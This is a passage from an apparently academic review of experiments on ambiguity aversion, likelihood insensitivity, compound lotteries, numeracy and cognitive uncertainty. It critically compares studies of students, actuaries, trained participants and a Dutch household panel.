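The effect looks small, though. If a person answers 50% to a share of the questions whatever the event, their response becomes flatter by about that share. A four-point difference between numeracy groups would therefore add at most about 0.04 to *a*. Even if every 50% answer in the less numerate group meant "no idea", those answers would add about 0.11, while typical values of *a* in Henkel's weather experiment were around 0.5 to 0.7. People may fall back on the middle more often when they fill in choice lists than when they judge their own health, but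 the Dutch survey gives no reason to think that "fifty-fifty" answers account for most of the insensitivity.

### Compound lotteries as a test of skill

To separate numerical skill from attitudes to ambiguity, researchers need a bet that is hard to evaluate but has no unknown odds. A compound lottery is such a bet. Suppose a deck contains either 25 red and 75 black cards or 75 red and 25 black cards, and each deck is equally likely. The chance of drawing a red card is

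0.5 × 25% + 0.5 × 75% = 50%

Someone who dislikes unknown odds has no reason to avoid this two-stage bet, because every chance is stated, but someone who can't combine the stages might avoid or misjudge it. In Ellsberg's urn with unknown contents, the player doesn't know the odds but has little to calculate if they may choose either colour. If the same people avoid both bets, poor arithmetic could explain both reactions, as Segal's two-stage model implies.

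Halevy (2007), in *Ellsberg Revisited*, tested this with four urns of ten balls each:

- **Known urn:** five red and five black balls.
- **Ambiguous urn:** red and black balls in an unknown proportion.
- **Ticket urn:** a ticket drawn from a bag numbered 0 to 10 sets the number of red balls.
- **All-or-nothing urn:** ten red balls or ten black balls, with equal chances.

Participants chose a colour to bet on in each urn and then stated the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. In the main experiment, 104 people could win 2 Canadian dollars per urn, and in a second, 38 people could win 20. Halevy counted people as neutral toward ambiguity if they set the same price for the known and the ambiguous urn, and as reducing compound lotteries to a single overall probability if they set the same price for the three urns with stated odds.

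Reducing compound lotteries and being neutral toward ambiguity went together almost perfectly. Of the 23 people who reduced compound lotteries, 22 were neutral toward ambiguity, compared with the four or five expected if the traits were unrelated. Of the 119 who did not reduce them, 113 were not neutral. Halevy concluded that failure to reduce compound lotteries is the underlying factor of Ellsberg's paradox.

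Noise probably accounts for part of this close match. Participants set their prices by moving a lever, and they had to set exactly equal prices to count as ambiguity-neutral or as reducing compound lotteries. Someone who moved the lever imprecisely would fail both tests, and someone who priced every bet at half the prize would pass both, whatever they thought about ambiguity. But noise does not explain the whole link. Wu, Fehr and colleagues (2024), in *On the Psychological Foundations of Ambiguity and Compound Risk Aversion*, report that Gillen, Snowberg and Yariv found a correlation of 0.86 between aversion to compound lotteries and aversion to ambiguity after correcting for measurement error. They also list Prokosheva (2016), *Comparing Decisions under Compound Risk and Ambiguity*, among the studies that found a strong correlation.

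Difficulty with arithmetic does not explain all of Halevy's results either. The people who failed to reduce compound lotteries fell into two groups of about equal size. One group valued the all-or-nothing urn as much as the known urn and the ticket urn less, as Segal's model predicts for people averse to ambiguity. The other group valued the ticket urn less than the known urn and the all-or-nothing urn least of all. The all-or-nothing urn is no harder to understand than a coin toss, so the people who valued it least must have disliked something other than the calculation.

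The link between reducing compound lotteries and being neutral toward ambiguity is weaker among people with more mathematical training. In *Experiments on Compound Risk in Relation to Simple Risk and to Ambiguity* (2015), Abdellaoui, Klibanoff and Placido compared engineering students with students of other subjects. In an earlier version of the paper, they reported that most participants who were neutral toward ambiguity failed to reduce compound lotteries. Almost a quarter of the participants who did reduce them were not neutral toward ambiguity, and all of these were engineering students. These students could apparently do the arithmetic but still treated unknown odds differently from known ones.

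Berger and Bosetti, in *Ellsberg Re-revisited* (2016), found something similar with students and policy makers. Most participants reduced the compound lotteries when the probabilities were simple enough, but they were not neutral when the first stage was unknown. Both groups behaved this way, so the result doesn't depend on an unusually mathematical group.

### Actuaries and students

In *Unraveling Ambiguity Aversion*, Aydogan, Berger and Bosetti made the sharpest comparison between more and less skilled people. They recruited 84 actuaries, who price insurance risks, at an international congress in Berlin in 2018 and compared them with 125 social science students at Bocconi University in Italy.

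Everyone valued six bets on the colour of a card. One deck had equal numbers of red and black cards, and the other five are in the table below. Participants picked the winning colour themselves, so the researchers could not rig a deck against them. For each bet, they chose between the bet and each of a list of sums of money, which showed the cash value they placed on it. Actuaries could win €200 and students €20, to allow for their different incomes, but the researchers paid only one actuary in ten.

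The researchers turned the cash values into premiums by dividing the difference between the two decks' values by the larger value. If someone values the known deck at €10 and another deck at €8.10, the premium for avoiding the other deck is 19%. A negative premium means the person prefers the other deck.

| Deck | Are any odds unknown? | Does the bet need arithmetic? | Actuaries' average premium | Students' average premium |
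|---|---|---|---|---|
| All red or all black, equal chances | No | No | −1% | 1% |
| 25% or 75% red, equal chances | No | Yes | 2% | 14% |
| All red or all black, unknown chances | Yes | No | 12% | 13% |
| 25% or 75% red, unknown chances | Yes | Yes | 11% | 18% |
| 100 red and black cards, unknown mix | Yes | Only if the person imagines possible mixes | 19% | 19% |

Students disliked the arithmetic much more than actuaries did. Students gave up 14% of the value of a bet to avoid the harder compound lottery, while actuaries gave up 2%, which is not clearly different from zero after correcting for the number of tests. Neither group minded the all-or-nothing deck with equal chances. When those chances were unknown, both groups gave up 12% or 13% to avoid the deck, although this bet needs no calculation. Both groups gave up 19% to avoid the most ambiguous deck.

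Aydogan and colleagues also estimated the effects of complexity and unknown chances together. Complexity added 12 points to the students' premium and 3 to the actuaries'. Unknown chances added 12 points for the students and 13 for the actuaries. Skill therefore seems to remove most of the dislike of complex bets but none of the average dislike of unknown chances.

The correlation between the premiums for the harder compound lottery and the fully ambiguous deck was 0.48 among students and 0.11 among actuaries. After correction for measurement error, using all the compound bets, it was 0.92 among students and 0.06 among actuaries. The close link that Halevy found therefore appears among students but not among actuaries.

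The figure for actuaries is low partly because almost all of their premiums for the harder compound lottery were near zero, which left little variation for anything else to correlate with. Judging from the standard errors, these premiums had a standard deviation of about nine points, compared with about 23 points for students. The actuaries' premiums for the ambiguous deck varied as much as the students' did, with a standard deviation of about 27 points, and this variation can't have come from trouble with compound lotteries.

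The counts of individuals support the same conclusion. Of the 96 students who were not neutral toward ambiguity, 77 also failed to reduce compound lotteries. Of the 35 actuaries who were not neutral, 20 failed to reduce them, while the other 15 handled them correctly and still treated unknown odds differently. In both groups, nearly everyone who failed to reduce compound lotteries was not neutral toward ambiguity (20 of 21 actuaries and 77 of 82 students).

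The same counts also qualify the claim that skill does not affect ambiguity aversion. Of the roughly 74 actuaries who gave a full set of usable answers, 35 were not neutral, or about half, compared with 96 of about 114 students, or more than four in five. Since the average premium for the ambiguous deck was the same in both groups, the actuaries who were not neutral must have demanded much larger premiums than the students who were not neutral, about 40% on average compared with 23%. Training may therefore lead more people to treat unknown odds exactly like known ones, while those who still object do so strongly. Actuaries may also just have answered more consistently, since neutrality again required exactly equal values.

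The premium for the fully ambiguous deck also had different predictors in the two groups. For each extra point of premium for unknown chances in the simple all-or-nothing deck, it was 0.74 points higher among actuaries and 0.43 points higher among students. Dislike of complexity had a clear effect only among students, whose premium was 0.25 points higher for each extra point of that dislike. Part of what looks like ambiguity aversion in a student sample may therefore be discomfort with a complicated bet.

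### Two limits of the comparison

Every deck, like Ellsberg's urns, gives an overall chance of winning of about one half. The experiment can therefore measure ambiguity aversion but not likelihood insensitivity, as Aydogan and colleagues note.

The results for compound lotteries are incomplete for the same reason. Students undervalued the harder compound lottery when the overall chance of winning was 50%, but they might overvalue such lotteries when winning is unlikely.

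Abdellaoui, Klibanoff and Placido varied the overall chance of winning and found that people became more averse to compound lotteries as it rose. People who undervalue likely bets more than unlikely ones respond too weakly to likelihood, and here every probability was known. Of the experiments with compound lotteries, this one comes closest to showing that a difficult calculation can produce insensitivity without ambiguity. The result would support the numeracy explanation more directly if the pattern were weaker among the engineering students. By itself, it could also reflect a dislike of two-stage bets among people who calculate correctly.

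The second limit is that the actuaries differed from the students in much more than skill. The actuaries were about 40 years old on average and the students about 20. Nine in ten actuaries had at least a master's degree, compared with about one in ten students. The actuaries also had an average of 13 years of relevant work experience and played for ten times as much money. The results were similar after controlling for age, gender, income and education, but such controls can't do much when the groups hardly overlap in age or education.

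The researchers inferred numerical skill from occupation rather than testing it. Some evidence within the groups suggests that training matters more than age. Undergraduates were more affected by complexity than graduate students, while age and work experience made no difference among the actuaries. But graduate students and undergraduates differ in more than numeracy. The engineering comparison avoids the age problem because both groups were students, and the gap there was smaller.

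Careless answering is a less likely explanation of the difference. The researchers discarded choice lists with no switch, several switches or a switch in the wrong direction. Such lists made up 3.3% of each group's total, excluding four actuaries whose lists were all unusable.

### Complexity and comprehension

An ambiguous urn might put people off because it is complicated. An urn with 100 red and black balls in an unknown proportion has 101 possible mixes, and thinking through them all is a much longer problem than evaluating a bet on a 50-50 urn. Aydogan and colleagues cite two 2016 studies, by Armantier and Treich and by Kovářík, Levin and Wang, that connect ambiguity aversion with a dislike of complex risks.

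People might avoid a complicated bet because they can't work it out, or because they dislike complexity even when they can. This distinction hardly matters for the actuaries, who showed almost no reluctance to take the harder compound lottery. Complexity alone also can't explain the 12% they gave up to avoid the simple all-or-nothing deck with unknown chances.

Complexity can also hide ambiguity aversion. RealKM's *The Ellsberg Paradox and the ambiguity and complexity of decision-making* reprints a summary by Chew, Ratchford and Sagi of their experiment, published in 2018. Participants first chose between Ellsberg's two urns and then faced an essentially equivalent but more complicated problem with decks of cards. The ambiguous bet paid slightly more, to break ties. Screening questions tested whether people understood the complicated version.

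People who understood the task poorly chose more or less at random between the two options, although many of them had avoided the ambiguous urn in the simple version. More than two-thirds of those who understood it well still avoided the ambiguous bet. So low comprehension made people look less averse to ambiguity, presumably because they did not notice which bet was ambiguous.

Random answers shrink *b*, the index of ambiguity aversion, but inflate *a*, the index of likelihood insensitivity. If complicated questions confuse less numerate people, their answers will show less aversion and more insensitivity than those of numerate people, even when both groups feel the same way about unknown odds. An experiment with bets at only one likelihood would detect only the lower aversion.

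Better understanding did not make people more likely to follow Savage's theory either. Among those with high comprehension, 69% preferred not to assign a probability when the odds were unknown, and 84% of those people avoided the ambiguous bet. The rest assigned a probability, usually 50%, and only 31% of them avoided the bet. To the researchers' surprise, people who declined to assign a probability tended to be more reflective, educated and analytic. The researchers did not assign people to these groups, so the figures don't show that education causes ambiguity aversion. But they are hard to reconcile with the idea that ambiguity aversion is mainly a mistake made by people who can't handle probabilities.

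### Teaching people to reduce compound lotteries

Wu and colleagues used random assignment to avoid comparing unlike groups. They taught half of 130 students at the University of Hamburg, excluding those with mathematical majors, how to turn a compound lottery into a single probability. The other half learned three rules of Dutch grammar, with the same kind of booklet, examples and practice questions.

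The lesson helped students calculate the overall chance in compound lotteries. At the end of the experiment, 83% of the trained students got it right for a symmetric lottery, compared with 55% of the others. For an asymmetric lottery, the figures were 74% and 28%. The asymmetric lotteries were hard. In one, an envelope held ten stones of two colours in one of 11 possible mixes, each with a stated chance such as 5/17 or 1/17, and the overall chance for one colour was about 58%.

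Between the lesson and the test, students chose between bets and known chances of winning the same prize. The bets were on symmetric and asymmetric compound lotteries, an envelope with an unknown mix of colours, and whether the price of a share listed in Hong Kong would be above or below a threshold. The researchers measured matching probabilities for each event and its opposite, and used them to calculate index *b* in percentage points.

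| Average aversion (index *b*) | Dutch grammar group | Group taught to reduce lotteries |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetric compound lottery | 14.4 | 2.3 |
| Asymmetric compound lottery | 13.9 | 4.3 |
| Envelope with an unknown mix | 22.2 | 17.8 |
| Hong Kong share price | 26.2 | 21.4 |

The lesson removed most of the aversion to compound lotteries, so this aversion came mainly from not being able to do the sums. Aversion to the ambiguous envelope and to the share price fell by only about a fifth, and neither fall was statistically significant. Aversion to the symmetric compound lottery correlated at 0.64 with aversion to the ambiguous envelope among students who had learned Dutch grammar, and at −0.01 in the trained group. The 0.64 is close to the correlation between two measurements of the same attitude, which was 0.68 for the compound lottery and 0.77 for the envelope.

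Wu and colleagues set out three explanations of the usual correlation before running the experiment. If people see ambiguous bets as compound lotteries and simply dislike compound lotteries, the lesson should change nothing. If they see ambiguous bets as compound lotteries and avoid both because they can't calculate, the lesson should reduce both aversions. The results favour the third explanation, that people dislike unknown odds and that a compound lottery feels like a bet with unknown odds to anyone who can't work out its overall chance. On this account, Halevy's correlation exists because low skill makes known risks seem ambiguous.

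Under that explanation, numeracy indirectly affects how people perceive ambiguity. A person with poor numerical skills will find more situations ambiguous, including bets whose odds are fully stated. The lesson could not make the share price less ambiguous, because no one can calculate the chance that a Hong Kong share will rise.

The experiment does not rule out a moderate effect of skill on ambiguity aversion. The fall from 22.2 to 17.8 has a margin of error of about eight points either way, so the data are consistent with anything from a small increase in aversion to a reduction of more than half. The researchers also estimated that going from getting both test questions wrong to getting both right would reduce students' aversion to the envelope by 12 points, with a standard error of 11. About 15 points of aversion would remain, which is clearly above zero. The evidence that ambiguity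 aversion persists after training is therefore stronger than the evidence that training has no effect on it.

As with the actuaries, the correlation disappeared partly because nearly all the trained students were close to zero on compound lotteries, which left little variation. But the average effects do not depend on the correlation, and they support the same conclusion.

The measurements cannot show whether the lesson made students more sensitive to likelihood, because two events are too few to calculate *a*. If the researchers had divided the Hong Kong share price into three bands instead of two, the experiment would have tested directly whether teaching probability reduces ambiguity-generated insensitivity.

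### Teaching the Ellsberg paradox

Teaching people specifically about ambiguous bets has a larger effect on how they respond to them. *Learning about the Ellsberg Paradox reduces, but does not abolish, ambiguity aversion* (Jia, Furlong and colleagues, 2020) analysed the choices of 119 adults between a 50% chance of winning $5 and another lottery that paid between $5 and $65. In some trials, the other lottery had a known chance of winning below 50%. In others, a grey panel covered part of a bag of red and blue chips, so the chance of drawing a winning chip could be anywhere from, for example, 25% to 75%.

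The ambiguous bags gave a 50% chance of winning on average, because each bag appeared equally often with red and with blue as the winning colour, and the researchers paid out one trial chosen at random. If a bag contained 30% red chips, for example, a player had a 30% chance of winning in half the trials and a 70% chance in the other half. Anyone who understood this should have taken the ambiguous bag every time it offered more than $5. At the start, participants took it 70% of the time.

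One group then worked through this calculation step by step and were corrected when they went wrong. A second group watched the calculation without doing it. A third group worked through a different probability problem, in which a witness identifies the colour of a cab and the right answer depends on how many cabs of each colour the city has.

Afterwards, people who had done the calculation took the ambiguous bag 85% of the time, and people who had watched it being done took the bag 82% of the time. The share did not rise among people who had worked on the cab problem. Adjusted for each person's general dislike of risk, the shortfall from neutral behaviour fell from 23 to 9 points for people who calculated and from 22 to 12 for people who watched, but grew from 22 to 27 in the cab group. Some aversion remained even though the researchers had just shown people that it cost them money.

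The participants seem to have learned a rule more than a skill. People who did the sums improved no more than people who watched, and those who could explain the paradox better afterwards did not change their choices more. Their explanations averaged about 1.3 to 1.5 out of 3. Trained participants also became about six percentage points more willing to take lotteries with known, lower chances, which the lesson did not cover. The lesson ended by telling them they were better off taking the larger prize, and some may have applied that advice to every choice.

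The cab group also practised calculating probabilities to learn about a bias, but its members became no more willing to take ambiguous bets. Together with the Hamburg results, this suggests that practice with probabilities does little to reduce ambiguity aversion unless the lesson deals with the ambiguous bet itself. Jia and colleagues could give such a lesson only because their design guaranteed an average chance of 50%. A family living by a river has no similar guarantee, so no equivalent calculation would justify treating the chance of a flood as 50%.

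## Experiments on mental effort and cognitive uncertainty

The probability lesson in Hamburg changed people's ability to calculate. Researchers can also keep that ability fixed and make the question harder, or reduce the time and attention people have to answer it. If answers then vary less with the likelihood of the event, part of likelihood insensitivity comes from the difficulty of answering and not from feelings about unknown odds.

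### How doubt flattens answers

Suppose someone has to say what a 90% chance of $20 is worth to them. They think about it and reach a judgement, but the judgement could easily have come out higher or lower. The cognitive-noise account assumes that people partly discount such a judgement and lean toward a middling default, the answer they would have given without thinking. Enke and Graeber (2023), in *Cognitive Uncertainty*, write the average answer as a weighted average:

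average answer = λ × best answer + (1 − λ) × *d*

Here *d* is the default and λ, between 0 and 1, is the weight on the person's own judgement. With λ = 0.6 and a default of 40% of the prize, the formula gives 0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 40% = 22% of the prize for a 10% chance, and 70% for a 90% chance. The best answers for someone who values money in proportion to its amount are 10% and 90%. The formula's answers fall on the same line as the test-case person's, 0.16 + 0.6*p*, although every probability here is known.

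The weight depends on how noisy the judgement is. In the working paper that preceded the article, Enke and Graeber (2019), in *Cognitive Uncertainty*, derive it from the standard rule for combining a prior expectation with a noisy signal:

λ = (spread of the prior)² / [(spread of the prior)² + (spread of the noise)²]

If the prior has a standard deviation of 30 percentage points and the noise has a standard deviation of 25, λ is about 0.6. If a harder question raises the noise to 40 points, λ falls to 0.36, and the answers for 10% and 90% move to 29% and 58%.

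Ambiguity-generated insensitivity needs something more, because index *a* compares ambiguous bets with known ones and noise affects both. If the default is the same for the two kinds of bet, the formula implies

*a* = 1 − λ(ambiguous) / λ(known)

*b* = *a* × (1 − 2*d*)

So noise produces a positive *a* only if people find ambiguous bets harder to value than bets with known probabilities. It produces no ambiguity aversion if the default is 50%, and only a little if the default is 40%.

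Answering some questions at random leads to the same average line. To try to separate this from leaning toward a default, an experiment in the working paper split a lottery's losing outcome into nine differently coloured ones. This should lower the default probability of winning from a half to a tenth. People then valued chances of a gain about ten points lower, and the drop was larger among those who felt unsure, as expected if they were leaning toward a default. The effect for losses was unclear. The 2023 article describes the results of further experiments of this kind as mixed and accepts both explanations.

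### Measuring doubt about one's own answer

Enke and Graeber measure cognitive uncertainty with one extra question. In their main experiment on risk, 500 online participants stated the sure amount they found as good as a lottery with a known chance of winning $15 to $25. On the next screen, they rated, as a percentage, how certain they were that the lottery was worth that amount to them, give or take 50 cents. Someone who answers 70% has a cognitive uncertainty of 30%. Participants reported some doubt in 83% of decisions.

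The researchers did not pay for accurate answers to this question, but the answers are not arbitrary. When participants saw the same lottery twice, their two reports of doubt correlated at 0.70. Participants who reported more doubt also changed their valuations more between the two occasions, although this correlation was only 0.27.

Another 500 people did a belief-updating task. A computer picked bag A or bag B with stated chances, drew a ball from it and showed the colour, and the participant estimated the chance that the bag was A. If A has a 30% chance of being picked, and 75 of its 100 balls are red compared with 25 in B, a red ball should raise the estimate to 56%. For forecasts, 2,000 people in the working paper's study estimated such things as the chance that a share index had gained less than a certain amount in a randomly chosen year.

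A slope of 1 in the table means that answers rise one for one with the true or historical probability.

| Task | Slope with no cognitive uncertainty | Slope with cognitive uncertainty at half its maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Valuing lotteries with known chances | 0.73 | 0.40 |
| Updating beliefs about the two bags | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| Judging stock market returns | 0.69 | 0.43 |
| Judging inflation | 0.76 | 0.46 |
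| Judging household incomes | 0.90 | 0.70 |

The last three rows come from the working paper, which measured doubt with a slider that widened a range around the answer, so the size of their drops can't be compared with those in the first two rows. The pattern is the same within each task. But people who reported no doubt still had slopes below 1, so doubt does not account for all of the flatness.

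Enke and Graeber found that sensitivity fell step by step from the quarter of decisions with the least doubt to the quarter with the most. This is evidence against the possibility that careless participants created the correlation between doubt and flat answers by clicking anywhere on the certainty question and giving flat answers too, because then the amount of doubt should not matter among people who report some. In the working paper, doubt also predicted flatter answers when they compared only decisions by the same person.

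### Making the question harder

To test whether difficulty itself makes answers less sensitive to probabilities, the researchers changed how they presented the odds. Some participants saw a prize of $20 "with probability (7×6/2 − 11)%", which equals 10%. Such expressions raised cognitive uncertainty by 45% for lotteries and 48% for belief updating. Other experiments used compound lotteries, for example drawing a whole number between 60 and 80 at random and using it as the percentage chance of winning. These raised cognitive uncertainty by 23% for lotteries and 33% for belief updating. Every change made answers less sensitive to the probabilities, although the best answer stayed the same.

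In the working paper, the slope fell with compound lotteries from 0.62 to 0.32 for gains and from 0.56 to 0.31 for losses. This result goes further than the experiments with actuaries and students in the previous section, whose bets all had an overall chance of one half. Enke and Graeber's participants overvalued compound lotteries when a gain was unlikely and undervalued them when it was likely, so a difficult calculation can produce likelihood insensitivity even when all the odds are known.

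Trying harder did not help much. The researchers gave 150 people six lotteries and told them that one had a 95% chance of counting for payment, while the other five had a 1% chance each. People spent 36 seconds on the important lottery and 25 on the others, but they reported the same doubt, and their valuations were at most slightly more sensitive to the odds. A similar test with belief updating produced only a marginal improvement. Both results suggest that people struggle more because they don't know how to work out the answer than because they lack motivation.

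### Ambiguous lotteries

In the working paper, 300 participants also valued lotteries with unknown odds. The description was nearly the same as for compound lotteries. It said that the percentage chance of winning was a number between 60 and 80, but participants did not know how the number had been chosen. Cognitive uncertainty was 26% higher than for lotteries with known odds, and the slope fell from 0.74 to 0.54 for gains and from 0.54 to 0.38 for losses. If people value money in proportion to its amount, these figures correspond to an *a* of about 0.27 for gains and 0.30 for losses.

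This drop is expected if such bets are hard to value. The set-of-probabilities model does not predict it, because the range extends ten points either side of the middle whether the middle is 10% or 70%, and symmetric ranges of constant width do not flatten responses. Compound lotteries, whose odds the researchers stated in full, flattened valuations even more, though in a different group of participants.

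These results should be read cautiously as evidence about ambiguity attitudes, because participants stated sums of money and were not asked separately about the odds. Henkel's weather experiment avoids both problems by using matching probabilities and asking about the odds. The slope of the stated sums mixes likelihood insensitivity with ambiguity aversion. Suppose a person's utility is the square root of money, and ambiguity makes them subtract five percentage points from every chance. They value known 10% and 90% chances of $20 at $0.20 and $16.20, and the ambiguous equivalents at $0.05 and $14.45. The gap shrinks by a tenth, although this person is averse to ambiguity and perfectly sensitive to likelihood. Their matching probabilities would be 5% and 85%, which are still 80 points apart and so show no insensitivity.

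But aversion cannot explain the whole drop. The working paper estimates that people valued an ambiguous lottery with a midpoint of 10% more than a known 10% chance of a gain, by about 5% of the prize. They valued one with a midpoint of 90% less than a known 90% chance, by about 11% of the prize. Someone who simply disliked unknown odds would not pay more for them when winning is unlikely.

The other reason is that doubt about one's best action differs from doubt about the odds. A person may have no idea whether next month will be warm and still be sure that a bet on it is worth €5 to them, or may know that a lottery has a 10% chance of winning and be unsure what it is worth. In Enke and Graeber's forecast question, people are explicitly asked whether their guess is the best one given the information they have. Their measure therefore captures difficulty processing information, whereas Henkel's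 intervals were meant to capture a lack of information. When ambiguity raises both, a correlation between cognitive uncertainty and flat answers does not show which of them is responsible.

The working paper's appendix reports a test that avoids the first problem. The researchers measured 200 participants' matching probabilities for an urn with balls of ten colours in unknown proportions, where between one and nine of the colours won. The slope was 0.63 (*a* = 0.37) among people who reported no doubt. It was 0.12 lower at maximum doubt, but with a standard error of 0.11, so the data do not establish a link between doubt and the slope. The text nevertheless describes the difference as significant.

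Enke and Graeber reply that the test is poorly suited to their theory. With ten colours, a person who starts by assuming that all colours are equally likely would have a default of 30% for three winning colours. That is the right answer, so leaning toward it would not flatten responses. This is a fair reason not to expect a link with doubt, but it leaves the slope of 0.63 unexplained, because it implies no flattening at all. Carelessness may explain part of the flattening without showing up as reported doubt, since the slider started at "completely certain" and inattentive people could easily have left it near there. The rest must come from something other than the doubt the slider records, such as the vagueness of the odds.

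### Flat answers without risk

In a 2024 study, Ryan Oprea extended the argument about difficulty by removing risk altogether. In a riskless version of a lottery, a 10% chance of $25 becomes a certain payment of $2.50, but the participant has to work out that amount from the same list of outcomes. Enke and Graeber report that people still overvalued the payments that corresponded to unlikely gains and undervalued those that corresponded to likely ones, and that this pattern was strongly related to cognitive uncertainty. If the study is right, much of what economists call probability weighting reflects trouble with combining numbers and has little to do with risk.

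Critics question whether participants understood that nothing in these tasks depended on chance. Someone who mistakes a certain payment for a lottery will value it like a lottery, so the two patterns will match even if attitudes to risk cause the pattern for real lotteries. Removing people who misunderstood does not fully settle the matter, because those who remain are probably also better at the arithmetic and might value the riskless payments correctly for either reason. A more convincing test would confirm that people know the payment is certain while leaving its amount hard to work out.

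This dispute has limited bearing on ambiguity. Oprea's tasks included no unknown odds, and a difficulty that affects known and ambiguous bets equally cancels out in a matching probability. Even if the critics are wrong, Oprea's result explains why people misjudge a stated 10%, but not why they misjudge an ambiguous 10% by more.

People also respond weakly in many settings outside lotteries. *Measuring Choice Difficulty* (Chambers, Masatlioglu and colleagues, 2026) cites 2024 work by Enke and coauthors that found weak responses in more than 30 experiments and linked them to higher cognitive uncertainty. The range of these experiments makes it less plausible that insensitivity is purely a preference about probabilities, though it does not show how much of any one weak response comes from noise.

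Chambers and colleagues also question how much such measures reveal. They compare three signs that a choice is hard, which are inconsistent choices, low confidence, and worse outcomes on average. They prove that in general none of these follows from the others, and that measuring flatness does not solve the problem.

When people choose between bets, a report of low confidence is weak evidence that they are choosing badly. Suppose that one option is better by $1 in 90% of problems and by $20 in the other 10%. A person who judges the small problems correctly and guesses on the large ones is right 95% of the time and loses $1 per problem on average. Someone who guesses on the small problems and judges the large ones correctly is right only 55% of the time but loses 45 cents on average. The second person should be less confident, yet makes better decisions. Confidence does track decision quality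 under certain assumptions, for instance when a task pays only for a correct answer.

Other recent work tries to define difficulty without asking people. *A distance-based theory of lottery complexity* (Principi, 2026) uses the average distance between a lottery's outcomes and the single sure outcome that best represents it. If people compare sums by their difference in dollars, a 5% chance of $20 scores $1 and a 50% chance scores $10. This fits the finding that people feel surer about lotteries with extreme probabilities. But the index depends only on the outcomes and their overall probabilities, so it gives "(7×6/2 − 11)%" and "10%" the same score, although people were considerably less sure when they saw the first.

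Principi also cites experiments by de Clippel and coauthors in which people undervalued complex options, as if complexity created an "internal ambiguity". The Hamburg experiment is consistent with this, since students who could not work out a compound lottery treated it like a bet with unknown odds.

### Time pressure and memory load

An experiment by Baillon and colleagues (2018) gives more direct evidence about index *a*. Time pressure raised students' insensitivity but not their aversion. The noise formula fits this result if the default is near 50%, because *a* then rises while *b* does not change. Vagueness is a less natural explanation, because a time limit does not change what students know about share prices, although it may limit how much of it they can recall.

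*Choice under uncertainty and cognitive load* (Dominiak and Duersch, 2024) appears to contradict this. Participants made six choices, each with no memory task, a light one or a heavy one, depending on their group. The load affected choices with known odds. It changed people's risk aversion, made them more likely to choose a plainly worse lottery, and made them worse at recognising that a compound lottery was equivalent to a simple one. Attitudes to ambiguity did not change, and Dominiak and Duersch conclude that these attitudes come from intuition rather than deliberation.

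But the experiment did not measure likelihood insensitivity. It tested ambiguity attitudes with Ellsberg's two choices, using bags of marbles instead of urns, so every bet had an estimated chance of one half. If the load changed a person's valuations from 0.16 + 0.6*p* to 0.26 + 0.4*p*, their *a* would rise from 0.40 to 0.60, but they would still value a 50% event at 46%. Their *b* would stay at 0.08, and they would still choose the known bag both times.

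The two experiments are therefore compatible, since neither found an effect on ambiguity aversion and only the one with time pressure could detect an effect on insensitivity. The memory experiment is also a coarse test of aversion, because it sorts people into only three groups. Someone who doesn't care which bag they bet on and chooses at random will be classified as averse to ambiguity a quarter of the time.

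An experiment in Enke and Graeber's working paper suggests that memory load might reduce sensitivity. Half of the 169 participants added up numbers that flashed on the screen while they valued lotteries with known odds. Their cognitive uncertainty was 15% higher than the other participants', and their valuations varied less with the odds. The researchers did not preregister this experiment, and it involved no ambiguous bets, so whether memory load raises *a* remains an open question.

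### What doubt reveals about numeracy

These experiments are evidence against a simple numeracy explanation, in which a person's skill determines how flat their responses are. The same person's valuations were flatter when the odds were harder to work out and, within one format, for lotteries they felt less sure about. A person's numeracy score does not change between questions, so numeracy alone cannot explain these differences.

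However, about half of the variation in cognitive uncertainty in the lottery and belief-updating tasks came from differences between participants. The researchers did not test skill with probabilities, so low numeracy could explain some of these differences. They did use Raven's matrices, a test of abstract reasoning with patterns. Each extra point on a scale from 0 to 4 was associated with about two points less cognitive uncertainty for lotteries, but there was no such link for belief updating or forecasts. The difference in cognitive uncertainty between the lowest and highest scorers would change the slope for lotteries by only about 0.06. A college degree made no clear difference.

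The effect may be larger than this sample shows. The researchers excluded everyone who failed questions about the instructions or an attention check, which removed more than half of those who started the main experiments. This probably excluded many of the people with the weakest numerical skills. For known odds, a 2022 study by Choi and coauthors, which Dominiak and Duersch cite, did find that people with lower cognitive scores distinguished less between intermediate probabilities.

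The effect of difficulty may also depend on skill. Someone who is good at arithmetic easily sees that (7×6/2 − 11)% is 10%, so the expression adds noise mainly to other people's answers. Limited time or attention can also make calculation harder. Dominiak and Duersch report that memory load especially hurt the choices of people with high cognitive ability, presumably because they were the ones calculating. They also cite a 2021 comparison by Deck and coauthors in which time pressure and three kinds of mental load all made people worse at mathematical problems. A student under time pressure may therefore behave like a less numerate student with plenty of time. If so, Baillon and colleagues' result is indirect evidence that low numeracy raises *a*, because time pressure flattened responses to ambiguous events more than responses to known chances.

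## Population surveys of numeracy and ambiguity attitudes

Most participants in the experiments on training and mental effort were students, or online workers who had passed comprehension checks, and their numeracy varies less than the general public's. If low numeracy flattens responses to ambiguous events, the effect should be easier to see in a sample that includes people who struggle with percentages. The most informative population survey is the Dutch study by von Gaudecker and colleagues, who tested people's numeracy and had them bet on the stock market for two and a half years.

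### Six waves of bets

The participants belonged to a Dutch household panel that recruits at random from the population register and lends a computer to households without one. The researchers invited the person in each household who makes the financial decisions. The final sample has 2,177 people who gave usable answers in at least two of the six survey waves, which ran every six months from November 2018 to May 2021. Their average age is 57.

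In each wave, participants chose between a known chance of winning €20 and a bet on what €1,000 invested in the Amsterdam stock index would be worth six months later. It could be worth more than €1,100 (as in 24% of half-year periods between 1999 and 2019), less than €950 (28%), or something in between (48%).

In November 2019 participants also bet on whether the coming winter would be more than 1°C warmer than the previous five winters, more than half a degree colder, or in between. The historical frequencies of these outcomes were 23%, 27% and 50%, almost the same as for the stock index, so differences between the two sets of bets are unlikely to come from one set having rarer events.

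The researchers used each person's stock market bets from all waves to estimate their insensitivity (on the same scale as index *a*), their aversion, and the typical size of their random errors. A clustering algorithm then sorted people into four groups, so that people in the same group had similar values on all three measures. The algorithm did not use numeracy, education or wealth. In the table, aversion is on the scale of index *b*, which is twice the Dutch study's own measure, and numeracy scores have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

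| Group | Share of people | Insensitivity | Aversion | Typical random error | Numeracy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near neutral | 30% | 0.28 | 0.00 | 14 points | 0.63 |
| Ambiguity averse | 27% | 0.71 | 0.30 | 14 points | −0.20 |
| Ambiguity seeking | 23% | 0.64 | −0.11 | 15 points | 0.05 |
| Noisy | 20% | 0.47 | 0.08 | 29 points | −0.72 |

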